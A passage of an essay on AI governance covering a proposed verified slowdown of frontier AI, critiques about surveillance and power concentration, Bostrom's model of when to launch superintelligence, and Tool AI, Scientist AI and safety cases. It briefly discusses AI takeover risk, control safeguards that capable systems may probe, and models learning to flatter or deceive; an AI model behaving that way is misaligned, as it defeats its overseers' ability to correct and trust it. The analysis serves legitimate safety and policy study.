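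It helps to consider these dangers separately, because a remedy for one can make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, describes a tension between control and distribution. Limiting frontier models to governments and trusted companies increases control. Publishing research and giving many people access spreads power, but some of those people would misuse it. Plan A does some of each by publishing the research but restricting the chips and the trained models.

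The ratings below are rough, and they assume that superintelligence is possible by about 2030.

| Path | AI takes power | A company or official takes power through AI | Governments abuse the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race (Plan D) | High: no time to find hidden faults | High: one company may win outright | Low at first, until a frightened government steps in |
| Spend some of the lead (Plan C) | High: only months for safety work | High: the winner is still one company | Low to medium: some domestic rules |
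| Government-led race (Plan B) | Medium to high: perhaps a year or two more | Very high: one project under one president | High: secrecy and emergency powers |
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | Medium: years for safety work, but the deal may fail | Medium: many companies, but few governments set the rules | Medium to high: monitoring covers most use of AI |
| Halt (Plan S) | Low while it lasts | Low, unless a government cheats | Medium to high: officials track chips and researchers, perhaps for decades |
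| Light-touch path | High: companies set the pace | High: little stops one company from pulling ahead | Low: few new powers |

Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away should worry mainly about the controls, and will probably prefer the light-touch path. Vitalik Buterin, also quoted by Mowshowitz, notes that people who call Plan A a threat to freedom rarely seem to think superintelligence itself would greatly concentrate power. He thinks their position makes sense if AI is a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is possible by 2030.

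In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in July 2026, Scott Alexander suggests that a company might take power without a coup, by winning the AI market as Google won search. If its AI replaced most workers, the company would collect much of the money that now goes to wages. Its government might then merge with it, seize it or lose a struggle against it, and ordinary people would have little say in each case. Plan A is supposed to prevent this by letting other companies catch up. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035, under the plan, about ten AI companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

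### What governments could read

Plan A's transparency is meant for AI research. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says people should obviously have privacy when they talk to ChatGPT. But the data centres that handle these conversations would also contain monitoring equipment. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that optical taps would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI and its answers, as readable text. By the 2030s, people might use AI to run a business, design a product or plan an election campaign, so a government that read all this would know a great deal about its opponents.

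The plan's main protection is "zero data retention", a company's promise not to store its users' questions or the answers. According to the critic, the plan caps the amount of computing that can come with this promise, and only fairly weak AI would qualify. The caps are easier to picture when divided among eight billion people:

| What happens to users' data | Worldwide cap, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | Share per person |
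|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | One chip for 80,000 people |
| A weaker, "probabilistic" version | 100 million | One chip for 80 people |
| No promise | 100 billion | About 12 chips each |

If all three caps were full, the promises would cover 0.1 per cent of the computing. They would cover a larger share in the early years. The scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the middle cap would cover half of them. If the stock grew a hundredfold, the same cap would cover 0.5 per cent.

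One chip can serve many people at once, so the two protected categories might be enough for most personal conversations. They wouldn't be enough for an economy run mostly by AI, and a company's plans or a journalist's notes can need as much protection as a private chat. Zero data retention also governs only what the AI company stores, so it doesn't stop a government from copying the text as it passes through a tap.

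Inspectors may be able to do their job without reading the text. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both countries have checked. This second centre could run privacy-preserving computations, which analyse data without revealing it. According to the report, governments could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

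A commenter on the critique suggested storing only conversations that an automatic filter flags as dangerous, warning the user, and deleting any that turn out to be harmless. This would protect most people, but even a good filter would make many mistakes. If people had a billion conversations a day and the filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, somebody would have to review 100,000 innocent conversations every day.

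### Models people run themselves

Someone who doesn't trust an AI company can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer. Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search people's computers for older ones, and Alexander says that phones and laptops wouldn't need a licence. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on phones and laptops would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's total, too many to link in secret. If production of these devices seemed likely to roughly double, governments might limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips to prevent AI training.

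Alexander thinks the ban would reduce freedom, though perhaps only slightly. The latest open models cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion. The critic answers that open models also protect people who don't use them. A medium-sized company can run one on its own servers, and customers can buy access from firms that specialise in privacy. As with encryption, if many ordinary people use a private service, using it doesn't mark anyone as a suspect, and others can switch to it if they need to. The critic admits that governments will probably restrict open models under any plan, but sees no reason to stop opposing the restrictions.

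Plan A would ban open models and instead make companies publish their methods, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. A user who distrusted American companies could then try a model from a company in another country. Alexander is less confident than the AI Futures Project that this would work. Washington could order foreign companies to block American users, and he expects that they would obey. A government could also ban open models but never make companies publish their methods.

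### The easiest part to drop

The critic calls privacy a "completely detachable" part of Plan A. The plan includes elaborate threats to stop the United States or China from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to make either country keep its promises about customers' data. The same threats wouldn't protect privacy anyway, because China has no reason to give up its own data centres over the US government reading Americans' messages.

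Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D. Fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would know much less about how developers trained it and how governments regulated it. He thinks a halt is the only alternative that could plausibly be less frightening. He concedes that the two governments could start Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but says this is also true of the other plans. He also says Plan A would still work without the ban on open models and with far more computing under zero data retention.

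He is convincing about Plan B, which puts the best AI in one secret government project, but the comparison with Plans C and D is less clear. Companies already watch what their users write. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the police. The US government can also compel companies to hand over conversations as evidence. But as one person in the discussion pointed out, a government that wants conversations for improper reasons currently has to lie to the company that holds them. A direct government tap would bypass the company, which could otherwise refuse, go to court or tell the press.

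If Plan A works with looser rules, negotiators should start with those. The main argument for the stricter version is the risk of terrorism. When another commenter predicted that open models would let terrorists engineer pandemics, one of the scenario's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. Those defences hardly exist yet, so it would be safer to loosen the data rules first and delay open models until the defences are in place.

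### A near twin for every plan

A commenter called Thane extended the worry about privacy to nearly all plans. Thane argues that any plan that both deals with the danger from AI and spreads power has a variant that deals with the danger in the same way but keeps the power for the people who carry it out. Those people will always have reason to prefer that variant. Plan A without zero data retention is one such variant. Thane thinks only a halt can avoid this problem.

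The argument works best against protections that don't benefit the governments involved, such as data retention rules. But each government relies on research transparency to find out whether the other is cheating, so neither could drop it and keep the deal. They could, however, show their research to each other and hide it from the public. Kokotajlo's fallback, in which independent auditors see the records if companies can't be made to publish them, would make this easier.

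Thane also treats the people carrying out the plan as if they had a single interest. In the United States, the private companies, Congress, courts and states that Friedman sees as obstacles to Plan A would also obstruct a version that gives everything to the president. A senator, for example, has little to gain from that version. China has far fewer such checks, and an emergency could weaken the American ones.

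Even a group that could seize power together might hesitate, because its members could then turn on each other. Suppose a plan gives five factions 10 per cent of the power each and the public the other half. If the factions shut out the public, each gets 20 per cent. But four of them could then shut out the fifth, and so on until only one was left. A faction that foresaw this, and rated its chances no higher than anyone else's, would be choosing between a secure 10 per cent and a one-in-five chance of everything. The gamble offers a larger share on average, but four times out of five it leaves the faction with no power. Many politicians would refuse it, though one who expected to win might not.

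A halt may not escape this argument either, because the governments enforcing it could exempt themselves and use their control of inspections to hide a secret project. While a halt lasts, though, the available AI is weaker, so there is less to gain from misusing it.

Kokotajlo replied to Thane that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. Thane doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much influence in the consortium, because China wouldn't accept a system in which they could outvote it.

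Many real constitutions could also have been written without their protections for citizens, and plenty of those protections have lasted. One reason is that rulers needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI would reduce that need. Buterin fears that people's "hard power" could fall to zero if superintelligence did every task better than they could, and in Plan A's scenario few Americans still have jobs by the late 2030s. Alexander hopes that legislatures and other institutions will use the power they still have at one stage to write rules that let them keep it at the next. If they do, they should write the privacy rules into the original agreement and into domestic law while voters still have some leverage.

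Governments would also protect privacy better if they depended on it themselves. One commenter expects European governments to want AI for state secrets, and therefore each to check that the others can't spy on it. If many companies sold equally good models, they could also compete for the public on privacy. The critic doubts that foreigners would get access to a service built for European governments, and isn't reassured by a choice between European, Chinese and American regulators.

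### The charge of authoritarianism

The technologist and author Ramez Naam, quoted by Mowshowitz, has a broader objection. He thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism" and says many good intentions ended that way in the 20th century. Naam supports outside audits of AI companies, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very fast, escape control and act against people. He currently thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is improbable.

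Alexander replies that the chip rules are ordinary regulation. Factories that make controlled drugs such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy from them, also have to register and accept inspections, and few people would call this a police state. He estimates that Plan A would make the chip industry more strictly regulated than 95 per cent of American industries, up from about average, and would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. The Trump administration had already told chipmakers in January 2026 to verify their customers' identities, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, and Alexander doesn't remember any of Plan A's critics objecting.

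This is a good answer about chip factories, which are few and belong to large companies, but it doesn't answer the complaint about taps. Alexander also mentions that pharmacies record each sale of a controlled drug in a database open to every doctor in the state, which is a closer parallel. Americans put up with that for a few kinds of medicine, but a record of everything they asked an AI would reveal far more.

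Mowshowitz argues that Naam is comparing Plan A with a future in which companies develop AI at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. If unrestricted AI caused a disaster on the scale of Covid, the emergency measures could easily be harsher than Plan A. He adds that pandemic rules, income tax reporting and the war on drugs have all restricted Americans' freedom without making the country authoritarian. The comparison with Covid is limited, because governments lifted most pandemic rules within about three years. Plan A's rules would last at least ten years, and officials would have AI that could read everything they collected.

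The two sides disagree less about what to do now. Fist and colleagues chose their 23 recommendations partly to avoid creating regulatory machinery that someone would probably misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Alexander doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be obvious. By then Naam might have the evidence he asks for, or Alexander might have less reason to want the plan.

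### If China catches up and the deal fails

Plan A spreads power among countries as well as companies, and China gains the most. In his Forethought essay on the compute overhang, Tom Davidson worries about what happens if the deal collapses. Even if both countries destroyed their new data centres, China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson finds it very plausible that China would end up dominant because of its industrial strength, probably under a single global dictator.

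He nevertheless calls the objection "far from decisive", because he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by much more. Whether he is right depends on how large that risk is to begin with. Suppose the deal has an even chance of failing, and that failure would make Chinese dominance 20 percentage points more likely than it would have been without a deal. Plan A then makes Chinese dominance 10 points more likely overall. That increase is worth accepting for someone who believes the plan would cut the risk of takeover from 50 per cent to 15. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent without a deal can at best break even, if Chinese dominance and AI takeover are equally bad. The added danger is smaller than it looks, however, because an American victory could also end in one-man rule.

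Davidson would like a version of Plan A that keeps more of the present balance of power between the United States and China. That may be impossible to negotiate. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz expects Beijing to accept equality in AI but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. If the deal succeeds, an authoritarian government could keep a large share of the world's power, and perhaps of the universe beyond Earth, for as long as superintelligence can protect its position. Mowshowitz says he would happily give up half of the reachable universe for an agreement, but accepts that others might not.

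## The argument over when superintelligence should arrive

Any plan that slows AI down also delays whatever good superintelligence could do. About 170,000 people die every day, so some 620 million would die during a ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040*, and an aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how long a delay is justified despite such losses.

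Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation might have only months to live. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because somebody who refuses to play is safe.

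Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which he calls a "person-affecting" perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction matters because a failed surgery kills one patient, while a launch that killed everyone would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the model has two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so everyone would have the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

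If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Hardly anyone proposes never, though. Even MIRI's halt has conditions for ending, so the more useful calculation is how long to wait.

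### How long to wait

Suppose safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant percentage each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has dropped to

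(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The second column below follows from the formula, and the waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
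|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when alignment research progresses very fast and usually pointless when it progresses very slowly. The longest waits come from a high initial risk combined with fairly slow progress. Nobody has measured how fast alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so people who agree about everything else could still choose very different rows of the table.

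Bostrom then makes people's preferences more realistic. The next table follows two of these cases, in which the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, as he adds one assumption after another:

| Assumption added | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None: every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
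| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to someone who already has many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years favours waiting because most of the benefit is centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth 18. A successful launch would then be worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

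A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. If life became ten times as good, the wait would shrink from 6.7 years to 4.1. Even if it became infinitely good, the wait would still be about three and a half years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. A large improvement can also make discounting favour an earlier launch instead of a later one, since impatient people don't want to put off something so much better.

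The last row reflects people's usual caution about risking their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. But the level of caution Bostrom takes from health economics is mild. When the risk starts at 50 per cent, people with that level of caution would still launch at a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### Old and young patients

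People of different ages have conflicting interests, which these averages hide. In the simplest timing formula, with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch in about four months, while someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from an early launch.

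Many philosophers and economists think that policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this would make the best arrival date for superintelligence earlier, because the old and the sick can't wait for the risks to fall. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom considers the view that a life is more or less complete by about 70, so that dying young is a tragedy but living to 500 would add little. If so, the best date for superintelligence would be considerably later, because young people would have much more to lose from a failed launch than old people would gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80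 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### Build quickly, deploy slowly

So far the model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research moves at a constant pace. Bostrom next separates the years before anyone can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence) from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it as an assistant, and then to slow as they run out of easier problems.

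In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for almost four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it is 39 per cent when AGI arrives and 20 per cent at the end of the two fast periods, 1.3 years later. That is the best time to launch, because waiting another year would lower the risk by only one percentage point, and 2.5 per cent of the population would die during that year.

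Bostrom also argues that if people could make AGI arrive sooner, they should build it at once, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch five years earlier than they otherwise would have. The risk at launch would be 26 per cent instead of 20. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice could do great harm if people followed only the first half and hurried to AGI without pausing. In the same scenario, a world that did this would launch with a 50 per cent risk, compared with 39 per cent if it had neither hurried nor paused. A pause is also hardest to arrange at that point, when several companies are weeks or months from the same goal. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that any current lead is only a few months,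 so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require an agreement. Plan A also pauses late, but it puts inspections in place years beforehand so that the pause can hold.

In Bostrom's model, a much longer delay makes sense if death rates fall. If AGI is available now and its risk starts at 80 per cent, the best pause is about six years. If medicine had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, it would be under three years.

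In the last version of the model, nobody knows how risky the system is, but developers can test it. The tests are crude, and a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails only one in five. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a date, much like a condition-based policy.

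Bostrom says that none of this supports a particular policy by itself, because real pauses can go wrong. If nothing bad happened after an early pause, people might refuse a later one that they needed. A pause that exempted national security would move AI work into the military. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing that, because leaders who were neither old nor ill might prefer to wait a few more decades, and so might their successors.

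### People who don't exist yet

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless and is especially surprised that Bostrom wrote it. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the well-being of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely. Häggström calls the paper's sentence postponing consideration of future generations a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions readers will still draw from the paper.

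In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view, like a party in a parliament. He added that philosophers often work out what a single theory implies, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

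That is a fair defence of doing the exercise, but even modest concern for the future changes the result. One reader imagined people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the simple case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6 per cent instead of 19.

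Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the best wait in the same case would be about 38 years.

### What people want, and whether they agreed

Häggström also objects that most people don't try to maximise their own healthy years. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families but concludes that it roughly cancels out, because some people want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and others want to hurry for their parents' sake. He accepts that the model omits the wish for humanity to continue.

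Another reader showed how much adding up life-years can conceal. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would be 42 years. That is more than 40, so the simple rule favours launching. Most people would regard this as mass murder, but the rule treats it as equivalent to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the share of people killed.

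The model also treats immediate death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers worried that superintelligence could instead leave people alive under permanent oppression, which would make an early launch less attractive. Bostrom notes, however, that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case the acceptable chance of misalignment would be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

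The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of superintelligence. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying people can analyse the trade-offs without settling who ought to decide, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He expects an imperfect process to decide the outcome anyway, so he wants to know which way to push it.

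The reply works for a reader who wants to form an opinion, but it doesn't help a company that is considering a launch, because the people who would bear the risk want different dates. A referendum wouldn't satisfy everyone either. If a young majority voted to wait 13 years, many older people who had voted to go ahead would die in the meantime, though they would at least have had a say.

Häggström most fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote it without its qualifications, and said that keeping to a careful public message had never been his strength.

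### Other ways to live longer

The case for hurrying also assumes that people have no other good way to avoid dying. Some readers complained that Bostrom calculated what would happen if medicine cut death rates without superintelligence, but never estimated how likely that was. Others suggested cryonics, or freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

Bostrom agreed that progress in preserving people or in ageing research would be a good reason to delay superintelligence. He thinks existing preservation methods might already work well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for them, and research on ageing has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed up ageing research, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

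Plan A's supporters hope that AI will cure cancer by 2035 without superintelligence. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to rush to superintelligence, because Plan A would put top-expert-level AI to work on medicine for years before taking that last step. If that cut the death rate by 90 per cent, the best wait in the simple case would grow from 9.4 years to 32. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments would still have to pass clinical trials and reach billions of people.

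### Why a decade or two and not a century

Plan A's supporters worry more about whether the delay can last than about deaths during it. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives four reasons to aim for a delay of a decade or two.

The history of arms control suggests that agreements weaken over time. Hidden compute also becomes more dangerous the longer a delay lasts. A covert project that needs 15 years to reach an intelligence explosion does little harm during a ten-year delay but could succeed during a 30-year one. Dangerous training also keeps getting cheaper, so inspections will eventually fail to detect it. Alexander thinks governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or an end to much economic progress.

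The table shows how quickly two of these problems might grow. It assumes that the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that training a dangerous model initially takes 100,000 chips. It also assumes that better methods make training 50 per cent more efficient each year, although the recent rate has been threefold, and it ignores improvements in the chips themselves.

| Length of delay | Chance that the agreement still holds | Chips needed to train the model |
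|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 60% | About 1,700 |
| 20 years | 36% | About 30 |
| 30 years | 21% | Fewer than one |

The assumptions are rough, and an agreement that survived its first crises might become more stable. Even so, enforcing a century-long delay would require extremely strict limits on research.

Alexander's fourth reason is that other catastrophes could strike while people wait, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural defences might not recognise). He also worries about falling birth rates and worsening politics. He considers all of these minor compared with dangerous AI over the next five years. But as alignment research lowers the risk from AI and the other risks build up, further delay eventually does more harm than good. He guesses that point is decades away, somewhat later than the other three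 reasons would suggest.

A version of the earlier calculation supports him if alignment research goes fairly well. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the best wait is 38 years if other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and about 17 years if that chance is 1 per cent. But if the chance is 0.1 per cent and alignment research cuts the risk from AI by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 170 years.

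A supporter of a halt could therefore accept all four reasons and still reject the deadline. If alignment takes 50 years, the fragility of agreements doesn't make superintelligence safer at year 20, but it does give governments a reason to use the early years well, when an agreement is most likely to hold. Alexander would drop the deadline once aligned AI could keep the agreement from collapsing, because most of the dangers he associates with waiting come from people.

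## Deciding what to build and on what conditions, instead of when

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimates how long to wait before superintelligence, and Alexander puts the wait at a decade or two. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve Plan A before its release, doubts that anyone can determine the right timing in advance. He advised the AI Futures Project to remove the dates from its scenario because, Mowshowitz reports, he thought readers would fixate on 2040 and miss the details, which he considers the valuable part. Ngo thinks that once a deal is in place, the pace should depend on things nobody can forecast, such as how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for.

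Ngo was right about the readers. Axios summed up the plan as a call for "delaying the development of superintelligence to 2040", and the AI Futures Project's own announcement explains the title the same way. The date also gives a misleading idea of what the authors want. According to Mowshowitz, they would prefer to hand power to AI more slowly than the scenario does.

Mowshowitz still thinks Ngo's advice was wrong. He argues that nobody can tell such a story well without dates, that critics would have complained first if the dates were missing, and that people who stop at the headline would never have read the rest. The AI Futures Project wishes it had separated its recommendations from its predictions more clearly, but says in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that most AI policy papers let their authors avoid making any real claims about the future. Dates do make a scenario easier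 to check, because a reader can assess whether factories could produce that many chips by 2033, but not whether they could do so "eventually". But a treaty is not a story, so its text doesn't need to include dates such as 2040.

A policy can state what must be true before each step toward superintelligence, instead of setting a target date. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, was an early example. In it, the company named dangerous abilities to watch for, specified which test results would count as a warning, and promised to define the next set of thresholds before its models crossed the first. OpenAI has asked governments for shared "safety bars" that would determine when and how development should slow or stop. It says developers should slow down if they can't otherwise meet some of them. Conditions can concern the kind of AI people build, the evidence that it is safe, or the institutions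 that have to exist first.

### Tools instead of agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would first decide what kind of AI to build. He describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of task they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do cognitive tasks). He thinks the danger comes from systems that match or exceed the most capable people on all three. In his view, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can safely be highly intelligent because it does nothing else, and a chatbot can safely be both intelligent and general as long as a person directs it. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

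To keep developers from combining all three properties, Aguirre would have governments measure and cap the compute that goes into AI. The caps would apply to running models as well as training them, since a system that thinks fast enough may be impossible to supervise. Companies that built highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. No one could develop the most dangerous systems without extensive guarantees of safety. Aguirre thinks humanity might choose to build them once it understands them and can govern them, but he gives no date.

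Aguirre's line falls at about the level where Plan A pauses, so Plan A would create the systems he wants to avoid and rely on them for alignment research. If Kokotajlo is right that people probably couldn't solve alignment by themselves in ten years, a world with only tools might stay at that level for a very long time. Aguirre might not mind, because he thinks many of the dangers, including concentrated power and mass unemployment, would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

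Tools would struggle to compete with agents unless the law restricted everybody. If an agent takes 1,000 steps in a day's work and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals would take more than eight hours. A company with 10,000 agents would therefore need about 10,000 supervisors, and a rival that skipped the approvals would have far lower costs. Liability would reduce this advantage within one country, but Aguirre accepts that containing AI in the longer term would require international agreements. Users can also turn a tool into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer.

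The rule also wouldn't cover an AI that did only AI research. Such an AI would be narrow, so it wouldn't combine all three properties, but it could still start an intelligence explosion. Aguirre's compute caps and his rules for especially risky systems might cover it. If so, the protection would come from those measures, and the three-part test would be a rough guide to where to apply them.

There is some support for limiting AI to tools as a temporary policy. The Foresight Institute published a scenario about a future with Tool AI and reported that nearly every expert it interviewed preferred such a future, at least in the near term. A commenter replied that only one of 39 votes went to banning agents when he surveyed Effective Altruism Forum users about AI policies, though he admitted that his question implied a permanent ban. Someone from the project agreed that the experts mostly saw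 tools as an interim solution that would let people build more autonomous AI when they were better prepared.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants to remove autonomy more thoroughly. His proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would be designed to understand the world without acting in it. One part would suggest theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each is. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities where the theories disagreed. Developers now train models partly to imitate people and to give answers people like, which can teach a model to flatter or deceive. Bengio hopes to avoid this by training the system only to explain what it observes.

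A Scientist AI could help researchers think of experiments, and might therefore replace some of the expert-level agents that Plan A relies on. Bengio also suggests using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if that chance was too high. Companies could keep their agents, so this is easier to reconcile with competition than a ban would be.

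But the guardrail would need to be extremely strict. If agents took a billion actions a day and it allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, it could let through an average of up to 1,000 seriously harmful actions a day. It would also have to estimate risk well in situations nobody had seen before. A system without goals wouldn't try to seize power, but its owner could ask it how to build a weapon, or connect it to a program that acted on its answers. Scientist AI would therefore reduce takeover risk much more than it would reduce misuse or the concentration of power.

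### Safety cases

Whatever kind of AI people build, someone has to decide when it is safe enough to go further. The usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes. An AI developer could have an outside auditor review its safety case, then submit it to its board or a regulator.

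To raise a capability ceiling such as Plan A's, a developer might claim that training a stronger model in a certain data centre has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. It would list the ways this could go wrong, such as the model escaping or someone stealing it, and provide evidence about each. Reviewers would look for mistakes and dangers the developer had missed. If the reviewers were satisfied, regulators would raise the ceiling. When deciding how much risk to accept each time, regulators must consider how often they will raise the ceiling, because a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each of eight steps adds up to nearly 8 per cent.

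Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that a developer could make.

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | It might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent this |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but wouldn't |
| Deference | AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe |

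The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as AI becomes more capable. Control measures then have to stop systems that are increasingly good at finding weaknesses in them. For a superintelligence, only the last two arguments are likely to be available. The evidence for them would be weakest at the step where a mistake would matter most, because both depend on knowing what an AI will do when it no longer has to behave well.

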